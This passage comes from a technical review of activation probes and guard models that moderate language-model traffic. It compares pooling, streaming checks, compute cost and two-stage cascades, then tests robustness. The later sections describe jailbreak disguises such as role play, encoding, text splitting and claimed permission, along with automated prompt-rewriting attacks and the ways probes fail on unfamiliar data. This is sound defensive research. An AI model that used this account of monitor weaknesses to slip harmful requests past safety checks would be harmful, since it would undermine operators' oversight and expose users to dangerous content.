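| F1, last token, highest layer only | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 83.8 |

The decline is gradual, so the final state retains a good deal of information about a request 200 tokens earlier. But the decline has not levelled off by 200 tokens, which is only about 150 English words. The second row uses the highest measurement from any layer at the last token. The paper calls this "max-pooling", but it doesn't test pooling across positions.

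Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a larger advantage for the last token over maximum pooling. They tested whether probes could tell true answers from false ones and positive reviews from negative ones in three models, using a layer a little less than halfway up. Maximum pooling had a lower AUC than the last token in all six combinations of model and task, by 0.05 to 0.10 for truthfulness and 0.04 to 0.08 for sentiment.

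In these tests, the probe learned its direction from last-token states and then applied it to every token. States in the middle of a text have different averages and a different spread, so a direction that works at the end may give them high scores even when the text is harmless. Sadeghi and Becker draw the same conclusion and note that they did not fit a direction to all tokens. Kramár and colleagues report a similar case in the Gemini experiments, where a probe trained with attention pooling but tested with the maximum flagged 43.97% of harmless long prompts, compared with 7.76% for a probe trained with the maximum. An operator should therefore not run an existing last-token probe over every token.

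Mean pooling, for which Sadeghi and Becker did fit a new direction, came much closer. It was 0.01 to 0.02 worse than the last token for truthfulness and about as much better for sentiment, though the gains were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A reviewer expresses an opinion throughout a review, while the truth of an answer may become clear only at the end. Harmfulness is a different property from both, but an unsafe response could resemble either one. Insults may run through a whole text, and a set of instructions may become dangerous only with the last step.

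### Verdicts while the host is writing

A last-token probe classifies a response when it ends. Software could apply the probe to the newest token at any time, but states in the middle of a sentence differ from the finished responses it was trained on. Guan and colleagues found that such a probe missed far more unfinished harmful answers than one that averaged all tokens.

Pooled scores are easy to update as the text grows. For the mean, the software keeps a running total and a count. For the maximum, it keeps the highest score so far, and for the maximum of rolling means, it also keeps the last *w* scores. Attention can be updated without recomputing the weights for the entire text, as Kramár and colleagues point out. Each head needs only two running sums, one of the unnormalised weights and one of those weights multiplied by the values, and the second divided by the first gives the current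 score.

In the invented example, with an alarm threshold of 2, the maximum would stop the short harmful text at the fourth token and the rolling mean at the fifth, but the rolling mean would let the harmless text with the stray word continue. A service could make up for the delay by displaying each token a few tokens late, so that the reader never sees the ones that trigger the alarm.

Checking a running score at every token can cause more false alarms than checking it once at the end, because a safe response has hundreds of chances to exceed the threshold instead of one. The operator should therefore set the threshold using the highest running score that each safe response reaches, not its final score. For a running maximum these are the same, because it never falls. A running mean can exceed the threshold early, when it averages only a few tokens, and fall back later.

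Training a probe to score every position is harder than updating the score at each token. Most datasets have one label per response, and an unsafe response usually begins with harmless words. If every token in that response is labeled "unsafe", the probe learns to flag phrases like "Here are the steps", or to classify the response by its prompt. If only the final token is labeled, the probe isn't trained on the earlier ones.

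Developers have dealt with this by adding labels for smaller units. ShieldHead, a 2025 classifier, runs alongside the part of the host model that predicts the next token and reads the host's final-layer states. It is trained on both token and sentence labels and can give a verdict at each token. The Streaming Content Monitor of Li, Sheng and colleagues is trained on labels for tokens and whole responses, using a dataset of about 29,000 prompt-response pairs. They report a macro F1 above 0.95 after the monitor has seen, on average, only the first 18% of a response. A verdict this early saves computation and keeps most of the text from reaching the reader. It may also depend heavily on the prompt and the opening words, so it is particularly important to test the monitor on responses that begin harmlessly and turn dangerous.

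Speculative Probing could also run during generation. After the main model has checked a batch of guessed tokens, the software can add the soft prompt to the confirmed text, read the verdict and discard the extra position, without affecting the generation. But Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their probes on complete texts, so it is unknown how accurate the verdicts on partial text would be.

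### When two positions are enough

For an ordinary chat message of a few dozen tokens, the state at the end of the prompt is a reasonable default. The best pooling rules score a few points higher on familiar data, but that gain could disappear on a new kind of prompt, and choosing a better layer might help about as much without reading more positions.

The case for pooling is stronger when users paste in documents, especially if a harmful request may be one sentence in many pages. No study here has measured a last-token probe on prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the length at which it fails is unknown. An operator can test a particular host by inserting known harmful requests at the start, middle and end of harmless documents of increasing length. If detection depends on the request's position, the last state is losing information, and rolling attention is the most promising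 replacement.

For responses, the choice depends mainly on when users see the text. A service that withholds each response until it is complete can use the last-token state, although the results of Guan and colleagues suggest that averaging the states across the response would miss fewer harmful answers. A service that displays text as the host model generates it needs to check the text during generation.

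An operator could treat prompts and responses differently, keeping the first-token state for prompts and pooling only over the response. Another option is to read single states at several points in the response, such as the end of every paragraph. The probe would be trained on responses cut at such points and labeled for the text up to the cut. This would limit how much harmful text a user could see before the next check, but it would require new labels for the partial responses.

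## Computing cost, delay and two-stage systems

In tests by Guan and colleagues, a last-token probe made more errors on complete answers than the guard models did, so the main reason to use such a probe is efficiency. It needs far less arithmetic than a guard model, but how much time and money it saves depends on which guard model the operator would otherwise run.

### Operations per text

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter for each token it reads. By this rule, a guard model with 8 billion parameters that reads 500 tokens needs

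2 × 8,000,000,000 × 500 = 8 trillion operations

A probe with 4.7 million parameters runs once per verdict and needs about 9.4 million operations, roughly 850,000 times fewer. These operation counts were calculated rather than measured.

The probe's input has the same size for every text, so its cost is constant, which Wu and colleagues write as O(1). A guard must process every token, so its cost grows at least in proportion to the text's length, or O(*n*). A linear estimate understates the guard's cost on very long texts because it omits the part of the attention computation that grows with the square of the length.

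Keeping computation constant as the text grows is less of an advantage than this contrast suggests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system built at Anthropic and reports a calculation that a linear probe reading 46 layers of a host at every token needs about 377,000 operations per token. This probe's total computation also grows with the text, but it remains a tiny fraction of the guard's.

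| Text length | Guard model, 8 billion parameters | Linear probe, every token and layer | Probe on one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 8 trillion | 188 million | 9.4 million |
| 5,000 tokens | 80 trillion | 1.9 billion | 9.4 million |
| 50,000 tokens | 800 trillion | 18.8 billion | 9.4 million |

Nearly all of the saving in computation comes from not running a second language model. Reading two token positions instead of all of them saves very little more, so the choice between them should depend on accuracy.

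Guard models can also be much smaller than 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues cite work that shrank one from 7 billion to 67 million, with some loss of safety. By the same rule, the small version needs 67 billion operations for 500 tokens, about 1% of what a host like LLaMA2-7B uses on the same text. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a compact encoder, which reads the text in both directions and outputs labels without generating any words, is competitive with guards 23 to 90 times its size. An operator satisfied with such a guard would save little more computation by switching to a probe.

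Some guards need more computation because they write out their reasoning before the verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) estimates that *c* tokens of reasoning multiply the computation by at least *c* + 1, or about 100 for the reasoning it observed. But this estimate counts each generated token as a full pass over the text. A server that stores its intermediate results processes only the new token at each step, so 100 tokens of reasoning after a 500-token text would add about 20% to the operations. The guard still has to generate those tokens one at a time, which adds delay. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained a small encoder and a reasoning guard on the same data and found no gain in accuracy from the reasoning.

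### The 2024 timings

Wu and colleagues measured the average time per query on the Jigsaw test set.

| System | Milliseconds per query |
|---|---|
| Legilimens | 0.003 |
| BeaverDam | 30.1 |
| Perspective API | 90.3 |
| GradSafe | 395.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 430.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 567.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 681.8 |
| GPT-4 | 801.7 |

Legilimens describes its method as over 10,040 times faster than the other methods. That figure is the time taken by BeaverDam, the fastest baseline, divided by the time taken by Legilimens (30.121 / 0.003). Because 0.003 has only one significant digit, the true ratio could be from about 8,600 to 12,000.

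They also timed each system on texts of different lengths and fitted a straight line to time against length. The slope was 0.02 for the OpenAI Moderation API, 0.003 for the Perspective API and 0.0004 for BeaverDam. For Legilimens it was −0.00000001, which is effectively zero and fits the claim of constant cost.

The 0.003 ms figure covers only the small classifier and excludes the host model's forward pass. This is reasonable when the host has to process the conversation anyway, but not when an operator runs a second model just to probe it.

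The OpenAI and Perspective systems are remote services, so their times include network delay and are a poor measure of computation. BeaverDam and Llama Guard 2 are similar in size, but their times differ by a factor of 14. Llama Guard 2 generates its verdict as text, which may explain part of the gap, but differences in setup probably contributed too.

Judging from the hardware, the time reported for Legilimens is probably the total for a batch of texts classified together, divided by the number of texts. The classifier's 4.7 million weights take up 9.4 megabytes at two bytes each. The RTX 3090 graphics card on which Wu and colleagues trained it can read a little under one megabyte per microsecond from its memory, so loading the weights for a single text would take about 0.01 ms, three times the reported figure. For a batch of 256 texts, the card needs to load them only once.

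Later measurements that include more of the process show a smaller speedup. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports 50 to 90 ms for guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on an RTX 3090. Probes that needed their own pass through a model took 16 to 26 ms. A probe that shared the host's pass added 4 ms to collect the states and compute the score, which makes it about 12 to 22 times faster than the guards. Khatri and colleagues report less than 1 ms for their classifier, which is nearly three times as large as the one in Legilimens. Classifying a single live request will therefore probably take only a few milliseconds, but much longer than 0.003 ms.

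### Stopping at the first token or waiting for the last

Khatri and colleagues express the total delay with guard models on both the prompt and the response as

*T*(prompt guard) + *T*(host) + *T*(response guard) + 2 *T*(network)

The paper's formula for delay with a probe is the larger of *T*(host) and *T*(probe), because the probe runs while the host generates. This fits a prompt probe whose verdict may arrive after the host has started writing. It doesn't fit a last-token probe, which can start only when the host has finished, so the two times should be added. The formula for guards slightly overstates their delay, because an operator can run the prompt guard alongside the host.

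Blocking a prompt at the first-token state saves the whole answer. Suppose a service receives 1,000 prompts, of which 50 are unsafe, and the host writes 400 tokens in response to each, or 400,000 tokens in all. At the error rates that Legilimens had on Jigsaw, the prompt classifier would have these effects:

| Prompts | Blocked | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe | 42 | 16,800 |
| 950 safe | 84 | 33,600 |
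| Total | 126 | 50,400 |

The service generates 12.6% fewer tokens, but two thirds of that saving comes from refusing to answer harmless prompts, and only about 4% comes from correct blocks. Even the 4% is too high, because a well-trained host model would refuse many of the unsafe prompts in a sentence or two. If those refusals averaged 50 tokens, blocking the 42 unsafe prompts would save 2,100 tokens, or about half a percent. Saved computation is therefore a weak reason to block early unless a large share of the traffic is unsafe, and the better reason is that the user never sees a harmful answer.

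Waiting for the last token saves no generation, and it can make the user wait much longer. At 40 tokens per second, a 400-token answer takes ten seconds to generate. A service that streams can show the first word almost at once, but one that withholds the answer until the last-token verdict makes the user wait the full ten seconds. If a guard model then takes another 90 ms, the wait grows by less than 1%. For such a service, replacing the guard with a faster probe makes almost no difference to the user, though it still saves the operator the guard's computation.

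Moderating during generation avoids this wait, but a guard that starts again at every check needs more computation. The guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* re-reads the answer so far at each sentence boundary. With a 300-token prompt and ten sentences of 20 tokens, it would read 4,100 tokens in total if it included the prompt each time, compared with 500 for one check at the end. Storing intermediate results between checks removes most of the repetition if the guard reads only from left to right. A probe that scores every token avoids the repetition because the host computes each new state once.

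### Costs outside the timing

The operator needs access to the hidden states inside the software that serves the model, which normally returns only text and perhaps token probabilities. To support Legilimens, this software would have to copy the states at positions *n* and *n* + *T* for every conversation, while processing many conversations of different lengths together. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which presents a standalone guard, adds that a probe can't screen a prompt until the host model has processed it. A separate guard can block the prompt before that processing starts.

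Labeled data is often the largest expense. If an annotator needs 30 seconds per text, 10,000 labels take 83 hours of work.

When the operator changes the host, the labels remain useful because they describe the texts, but the probe usually has to be retrained, which means running the new host over every training text. For the 88,657 training items in BeaverTails, at an assumed 100 tokens each, a 7-billion-parameter host needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. A graphics card that performs 30 trillion operations per second would finish in a little over an hour. Choosing new thresholds and checking the errors will probably take longer than the training.

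Reading a single position makes training more convenient. Storing one vector per text takes about 0.7 gigabytes for all of BeaverTails, while storing the states of all 32 layers of LLaMA2 at every token would take about 2.3 terabytes. Cunningham and colleagues found that moving such large amounts of data was slower than recomputing the states during training.

They also found that faults in the surrounding software could let harmful exchanges through even when the classifier worked well, and they recommend testing the system end to end. Such faults can occur in more places with a probe than with a separate guard, because a probe depends on the right layer, position, chat format and numeric precision as well as the right text.

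### How a two-stage system saves computation

An operator can combine a cheap classifier with an expensive one. In a two-stage system, or cascade, the cheap classifier screens everything, and the larger one sees only what the first flags. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per text, the second costs *c*₂, and the first sends on a share *p* of the traffic, the expected cost per text is

*c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂

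The share *p* depends on the first stage's errors and on how much traffic is unsafe. If *u* is the unsafe share, then

*p* = *u* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *u*) × FPR

where FNR and FPR are the first stage's false negative and false positive rates.

In one example, the first stage is the Legilimens response classifier with LLaMA2, the second is BeaverDam, and 1% of responses are unsafe. Legilimens flagged 11.98% of safe responses and missed 11.35% of unsafe ones, so the share it flags is *p* = 0.01 × 0.8865 + 0.99 × 0.1198 = 12.7%. BeaverDam has 7 billion parameters and needs 7 trillion operations for an exchange of 500 tokens. Running it only on flagged responses takes an average of 0.89 trillion operations per exchange, about an eighth of what running it on everything would take. The probe's 9.4 million operations are too few to affect the total.

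The cascade also raises fewer false alarms, because it flags a response only when both stages do. BeaverDam alone flagged 4.75% of safe responses, so the cascade would flag at most 4.75%, and 0.57% if BeaverDam's errors were independent of the probe's. But the second stage cannot catch unsafe responses that the first has let through. BeaverDam alone missed 8.1% of unsafe responses, while the cascade would miss at least 11.35%, and about 18.5% if the errors were independent.

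The first stage therefore needs a lower threshold than a classifier used alone. If a lower threshold reduced the probe's misses to 3% and raised its false alarms to 30%, the cascade would pass 30.7% of the traffic to the second stage. It would use 2.1 trillion operations per exchange, still less than a third of what BeaverDam uses alone. The extra false alarms would add computation and a short delay, but the larger classifier can clear most of them before they affect a user.

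The first stage can be a separate classifier instead of a probe. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) proposes a compact encoder for routine traffic, with a stronger model for uncertain or difficult texts. It reports that large guard models still do better on responses, multilingual text and ambiguous cases that require a longer context. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a fast topic classifier as a first stage. Neither classifier needs the host model's hidden states, so an operator can use this arrangement with a closed model.

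### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe as the first stage of a system that guards Anthropic's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This task is much narrower than general content moderation. At every token, the probe concatenates the states from all the host's layers and computes a weighted sum of their values, *z*(*t*).

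To suppress isolated high scores, they train the probe on *s*(*t*), the rolling mean of the scores over 16 tokens. In use, they replace the rolling mean with an exponential moving average because it requires storing only one number. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so the harmless opening of a harmful answer is labeled "harmful" too. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting the loss at each token:

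*L* = Σ *w*(*t*) × ℓ(*y*, *s*(*t*))

Here *y* is the label of the exchange and ℓ is the cross-entropy classification loss. The weight *w*(*t*) is proportional to exp(*s*(*t*) / *τ*), and the weights sum to 1. The temperature *τ* is 1.

For illustration, suppose that an exchange has only two scored positions, with averaged scores of −3 and 2. The weights are 0.7% and 99.3%.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
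|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.59 | 0.15 |
| Harmless | 1.09 | 2.11 |

The probe correctly gives the innocent opening of the harmful exchange a low score, and the weighted loss barely penalises it. In the harmless exchange, the score of 2 is a false alarm, and the weighting nearly doubles the loss. This weighting suits streaming, where one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to get around the safeguards, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe let fewer harmful answers through than the smaller of two guard models and nearly matched the larger, which they had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It did best with both the smoothing and the weighted loss, and with all layers instead of a selection. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the guards did. It also learned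 from labels produced by a larger guard, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, so its accuracy partly depends on a guard that takes a lot of compute but runs only during training.

In the complete system, the probe watches every exchange as the host writes. When its score exceeds a threshold, the software sends the exchange to the Haiku guard and combines the two scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(guard)

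Keeping the probe's score in the final decision improves accuracy because the probe and the guard model tend to make different mistakes. Two guard models agreed with each other more than the probe and guard model did, and combining them helped less.

The table compares this system with three earlier versions. An exchange classifier is a guard that reads the answer together with the prompt. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

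| System | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompt and response | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small guard, then larger guard | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and guard together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The formula for expected compute reproduces these savings well. In the cascade of two guards, the first guard used about a third as much compute as the second and sent on about 10% of the traffic, so the average compute was 0.333 + 0.10 = 0.433 times that of the second guard. A probe uses almost no compute and sent on 5.5% of the traffic, so using it as the first stage lowers the average to 0.055. This is a 7.9-fold reduction, close to the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

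They also report a more than 40-fold reduction in computation compared with the single exchange classifier, but the probe accounts for only part of this. A newer guard model and a more efficient software pipeline had already reduced computation by a factor of three. Compared with running the newer guard on everything, the final system uses about one-fourteenth of the computation.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would send 55,000 to the guard, and the system would refuse 500. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for the original Constitutional Classifiers of 2025. But their own version of that older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The systems also ran at different times, so small differences in their refusal rates mean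 little. A refusal rate includes correct refusals, so it is not a false positive rate.

The final system has the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but that rate is very uncertain because it is based on one discovery. The evidence that adding the probe preserved protection while greatly reducing computation is stronger than the evidence that it improved protection.

### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade for prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Their rolling-attention probe has two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier. The probe can therefore flag an obvious attack without calling the larger model, which Anthropic's design does not allow.

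The procedure for choosing the thresholds starts by sending every prompt to Flash. It then gradually lets the probe decide the prompts with the lowest and highest scores. Each step extends the probe's share from whichever end of the score range adds the least error per Flash call avoided. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is right about some prompts that Flash gets wrong.

The error measure is a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The error was 2.64% for the probe alone and 2.04% for Flash alone. A cascade that called Flash on about 8% of prompts had a lower error than either. Beyond an optimal share, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger and more expensive model, was a less effective second stage than Flash at every cost level.

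Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade that beats Flash costs roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. By the expected-cost formula, calling Flash on 8% of prompts of average length would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash alone, and a cost of a fiftieth would correspond to calling it on 2%. The 8% and the fiftieth probably describe different threshold settings.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the published curves come from varying the thresholds on the test data. The saving in computation is much more certain because it depends mainly on how often the system calls Flash.

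## Reliability on jailbreak prompts and unfamiliar data

People who want harmful answers often disguise their requests, and ordinary users also write prompts unlike those in a training set. Legilimens did well in its developers' jailbreak tests. Later studies found that similar probes can fail badly on unfamiliar data, and that guard models have some of the same weaknesses.

### Training on rewritten prompts

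Wu and colleagues tested four kinds of jailbreak prompts. Three change the setting or apparent purpose of a request through role play, presenting the question as another task, or claiming special permission. The fourth changes only the form of the text, for example by encoding it or splitting it up.

As a defence, the researchers had LLaMA2 rewrite 20% of the unsafe training prompts as jailbreak prompts and kept the "unsafe" labels. The table shows, in per cent, how this affected joint moderation of disguised prompts.

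| Host | Accuracy without rewriting | Accuracy with rewriting | Encoded or split items missed without rewriting | Encoded or split items missed with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3 | 96.8 | 98.2 | 18.3 | 15.3 |
| LLaMA2 | 94.7 | 97.3 | 37.8 | 13.3 |
| Falcon | 95.4 | 98.8 | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Dolly | 85.6 | 94.0 | 36.4 | 29.1 |
| Vicuna | 89.6 | 93.9 | 39.4 | 22.4 |

Rewriting helped with all five host models and did not increase false alarms, which stayed below 2%. Most of the remaining misses involved encoded or split text. With LLaMA2, the classifier missed almost no prompts that used the other three disguises, but with Vicuna it missed 16.9% of the recast questions and 10.0% of the prompts that claimed special permission.

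Wu and colleagues suggest that the host models may not understand the encoded text. If so, some of these misses matter little, because a model that cannot understand a request is unlikely to fulfil it. The test cannot show whether this is true, because its responses came from BeaverTails and not from the host models.

The safe exchanges in this test came from Alpaca-GPT4 and did not use jailbreak templates. A classifier could therefore do well by flagging every such template, and differences between the two sources already make the joint task easy. The test would not show that such a classifier also blocks innocent role play.

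It is also unclear how new the templates were to the classifier. Wu and colleagues describe them as unseen in training, but the LLaMA2 result is identical to the one in their comparison with seven baselines, where they say they trained on each dataset's own training split.

### Automated attacks

PAIR and TAP are tools in which a language model keeps rewriting a prompt, using the host's replies to improve each attempt. Wu and colleagues used 30 harmful goals from BeaverTails and 50 from AdvBench, allowing up to 60 attempts per goal with PAIR and 70 with TAP. The table shows the percentage of goals achieved against Vicuna, as judged by GPT-4.

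| Tool and goals | No moderator | Legilimens without rewriting | Legilimens with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, 30 goals | 93.3 | 53.3 | 3.3 |
| TAP, 30 goals | 93.3 | 40.0 | 3.3 |
| PAIR, 50 goals | 100.0 | 68.0 | 12.0 |
| TAP, 50 goals | 96.0 | 66.0 | 16.0 |

Without the rewritten training prompts, at least two fifths of the attacks still succeeded, so the rewriting is essential to this defence. GPT-4 sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. A manual check lowered PAIR's success rate without a moderator from 93.3% to 73.3% on the 30 goals, but the rate with a moderator stayed at 3.3%.

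The samples are small. A rate of 3.3% is one success in 30, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%. The 16% rate is 8 successes in 50, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 29%. PAIR achieved only one goal in each set against LLaMA2 without a moderator, so results on that host add little evidence. All five hosts are small models from 2023.

Wu and colleagues also tried three older attacks on text classifiers, which alter characters or rephrase sentences. None succeeded on a sample of 200 items from OIG-Safety. They excluded attackers with access to the host's internals. An attacker who can optimise text against the internal states can probably defeat such a probe, as happened to the one built by Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*

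### Unsafe prompts from other datasets

Wu and colleagues trained Legilimens on unsafe questions from BeaverTails and an equal number of safe prompts from PIQA, a dataset about everyday physical tasks. On held-out prompts from these two sources, its accuracy was 96.1% to 98.6%. They then tested the classifier on unfamiliar prompts from six other datasets. The table gives the percentage of prompts it flagged.

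| Test set (prompts) | ChatGLM3 | LLaMA2 | Falcon | Dolly | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (320) | 90.9 | 79.7 | 59.4 | 82.2 | 73.8 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (100) | 99.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 96.0 | 99.0 |
| MaliciousInstructions (100) | 99.0 | 100.0 | 87.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| JADE (80) | 90.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 91.3 | 83.8 |
| HExPHI (330) | 98.8 | 96.1 | 80.9 | 91.2 | 91.5 |
| TDCRedTeaming (50) | 96.0 | 86.0 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 84.0 |

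Wu and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but all six sets contain only unsafe prompts. The figures therefore measure the share of unsafe prompts detected and can't be used to estimate the rate of false alarms.

Detection also depended heavily on the host model. The classifier missed 130 of the 320 HarmBench prompts with Falcon and 29 with ChatGLM3, although its accuracy on familiar data was slightly higher with Falcon.

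### Harmful meaning or familiar phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes learn surface patterns instead of harmfulness. As probes, they trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, on the final-layer state at the last token of the prompt, much as Legilimens does for prompt moderation. They trained each probe on one safe and one unsafe dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the safe prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

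| Host | Unsafe training set | Familiar data | Dolly prompts (safe) | HarmBench (unsafe) | AdvBench (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The larger host did no better, although Wu and colleagues expected larger hosts to do so. A lack of information alone can't explain detection rates this low. If a probe flags fewer than 1% of unsafe prompts, it must be scoring some feature of them as evidence of safety.

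One likely reason is grammatical form. The unsafe training prompts are mostly questions, while Alpaca consists largely of instructions, as do HarmBench and AdvBench. A probe that learned to tell questions from instructions would label most of both unsafe test sets as safe. Legilimens may have detected far more of HarmBench because it took its safe examples from PIQA. But it also used many more training examples and a different classifier, so comparing the two results can't show which difference was responsible.

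Wang and colleagues tested the role of phrasing more directly. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of a prompt with something innocent but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased the innocent prompts. The results for AdvBench were as follows, in per cent.

| Host | Accuracy on original data | Innocent prompts passed, same structure | Innocent prompts passed, paraphrased |
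|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes flagged about three quarters of the innocent prompts until the phrasing changed. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest questions that contain alarming words. A simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data, usually above 95%. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar result on jailbreak prompts for a classifier that uses only single words. High accuracy on such data is therefore weak evidence that a probe has learned anything about harm.

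Refusal training does not explain the failure, even though the first-token state tends to group prompts by whether the host will refuse them. Probes on base models, which have not had this training, detected 33% to 47% of AdvBench prompts, about as poor a result as the 34% to 43% for probes on the instruction-tuned versions.

However, the probes in these experiments were trained on two narrow datasets, and the hidden states may contain information they didn't learn to use. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of them correctly. The models can evidently recognise the harm, though they may do some of the necessary computation only when asked.

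### Leaving out a whole dataset

More varied training data should make it harder for a probe to rely on the style of one source. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested this with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection. He trained linear probes on the state at the last token of the user's message. With Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained and tested on all the datasets had an AUC of 0.996. When he tested on each dataset after leaving it out of training, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four host models, the drop in AUC ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

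A classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, using a sparse representation of the hidden states. Eleven of the datasets were entirely safe or entirely unsafe, so recognising the source was often enough to predict the label. But the drop was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both safe and unsafe prompts.

Fomin looked for shortcuts by decomposing the states into features and checking whether a feature kept its weight when a dataset disappeared from training. For feature *j*, he computed

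*r*(*j*) = the smallest value over all datasets *i* of *w*(*j*, without *i*) / *w*(*j*)

where *w*(*j*) is the feature's weight after training on all datasets. If a weight of 2 falls to 0.2 without one dataset, *r* is 0.1, and the feature depends heavily on that dataset. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. Balancing the classes, reweighting examples and trying to remove information about the source did not close the gap.

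The choice of token also mattered, but neither position was consistently better. The detection rate on HarmBench prompts was 65% using the last template token, which gives the first-token state, and 43% using the last token of the user's text. On LLMail, a set of prompt-injection attacks, the rates were 29% and 71%, respectively.

Guard models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten of them on new adversarial prompts. Accuracy fell by 57.2 points in one model, but only by 6.5 in Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and 9.9 in Llama Guard 3 1B. In Fomin's comparison at equal false positive rates, probes outperformed Llama Guard and PromptGuard 2, a smaller text classifier, on attacks hidden in documents or tool outputs. However, the guards had less information because they could not receive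 descriptions of the available tools.

### The same subject with a different purpose

Schwarz (2026) argues in *The Entanglement Wall* that probes trained on broad contrasts detect risky subjects but cannot reliably judge differences in context, such as whether a question about how a malicious program works comes from a security analyst who wants to remove it or an attacker who wants to deploy it. He built 450 pairs of requests, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same subject.

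He trained his main probes on 100 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 harmless Alpaca requests. He set each threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests, then applied it unchanged. The ranges below cover five host models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

| Measure | Broad test (AdvBench and XSTest) | 70 matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Harmful requests detected | 94.4%–97.8% | 94.3%–100% |
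| Harmless requests blocked | 0%–1.2% | 68.6%–98.6% |

The probes still scored the harmful request higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs. But a moderator must apply one threshold to all subjects, so ranking each pair correctly is not enough. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 7 in one pair, and 6 and 4 in another. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold that catches the harmful request at 6 also blocks the harmless one at 7. Even with thresholds chosen on other matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was 23% to 33%.

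Other types of classifier trained on the same 200 requests made the opposite error, blocking at most 21.4% of the harmless requests but catching only 20% to 67.1% of the harmful ones. Text-only classifiers, which used word or character patterns instead of hidden states, did worse than the probes, with AUCs of 0.535 and 0.567 on the matched pairs. The narrow training data is therefore at least part of the problem.

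Three of the five host models met all of Schwarz's criteria for a failure of this kind, and the evidence for the other two was mixed. The main probes used the highest value of each number in the internal state across all tokens, rather than the state at one position, so the results may not apply exactly to Legilimens. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz alone reviewed and labeled them.

He did not test guard models, but other evidence suggests they have related problems. *Safety Reconstructed* found that many guards' scores jump when an unsafe-looking fragment appears in an XSTest prompt. In its response tests, the prompt changed the verdict in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and several other guards. Sadhu and colleagues report that WildGuard flagged 75% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in OR-Bench.

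### Applying a written rule

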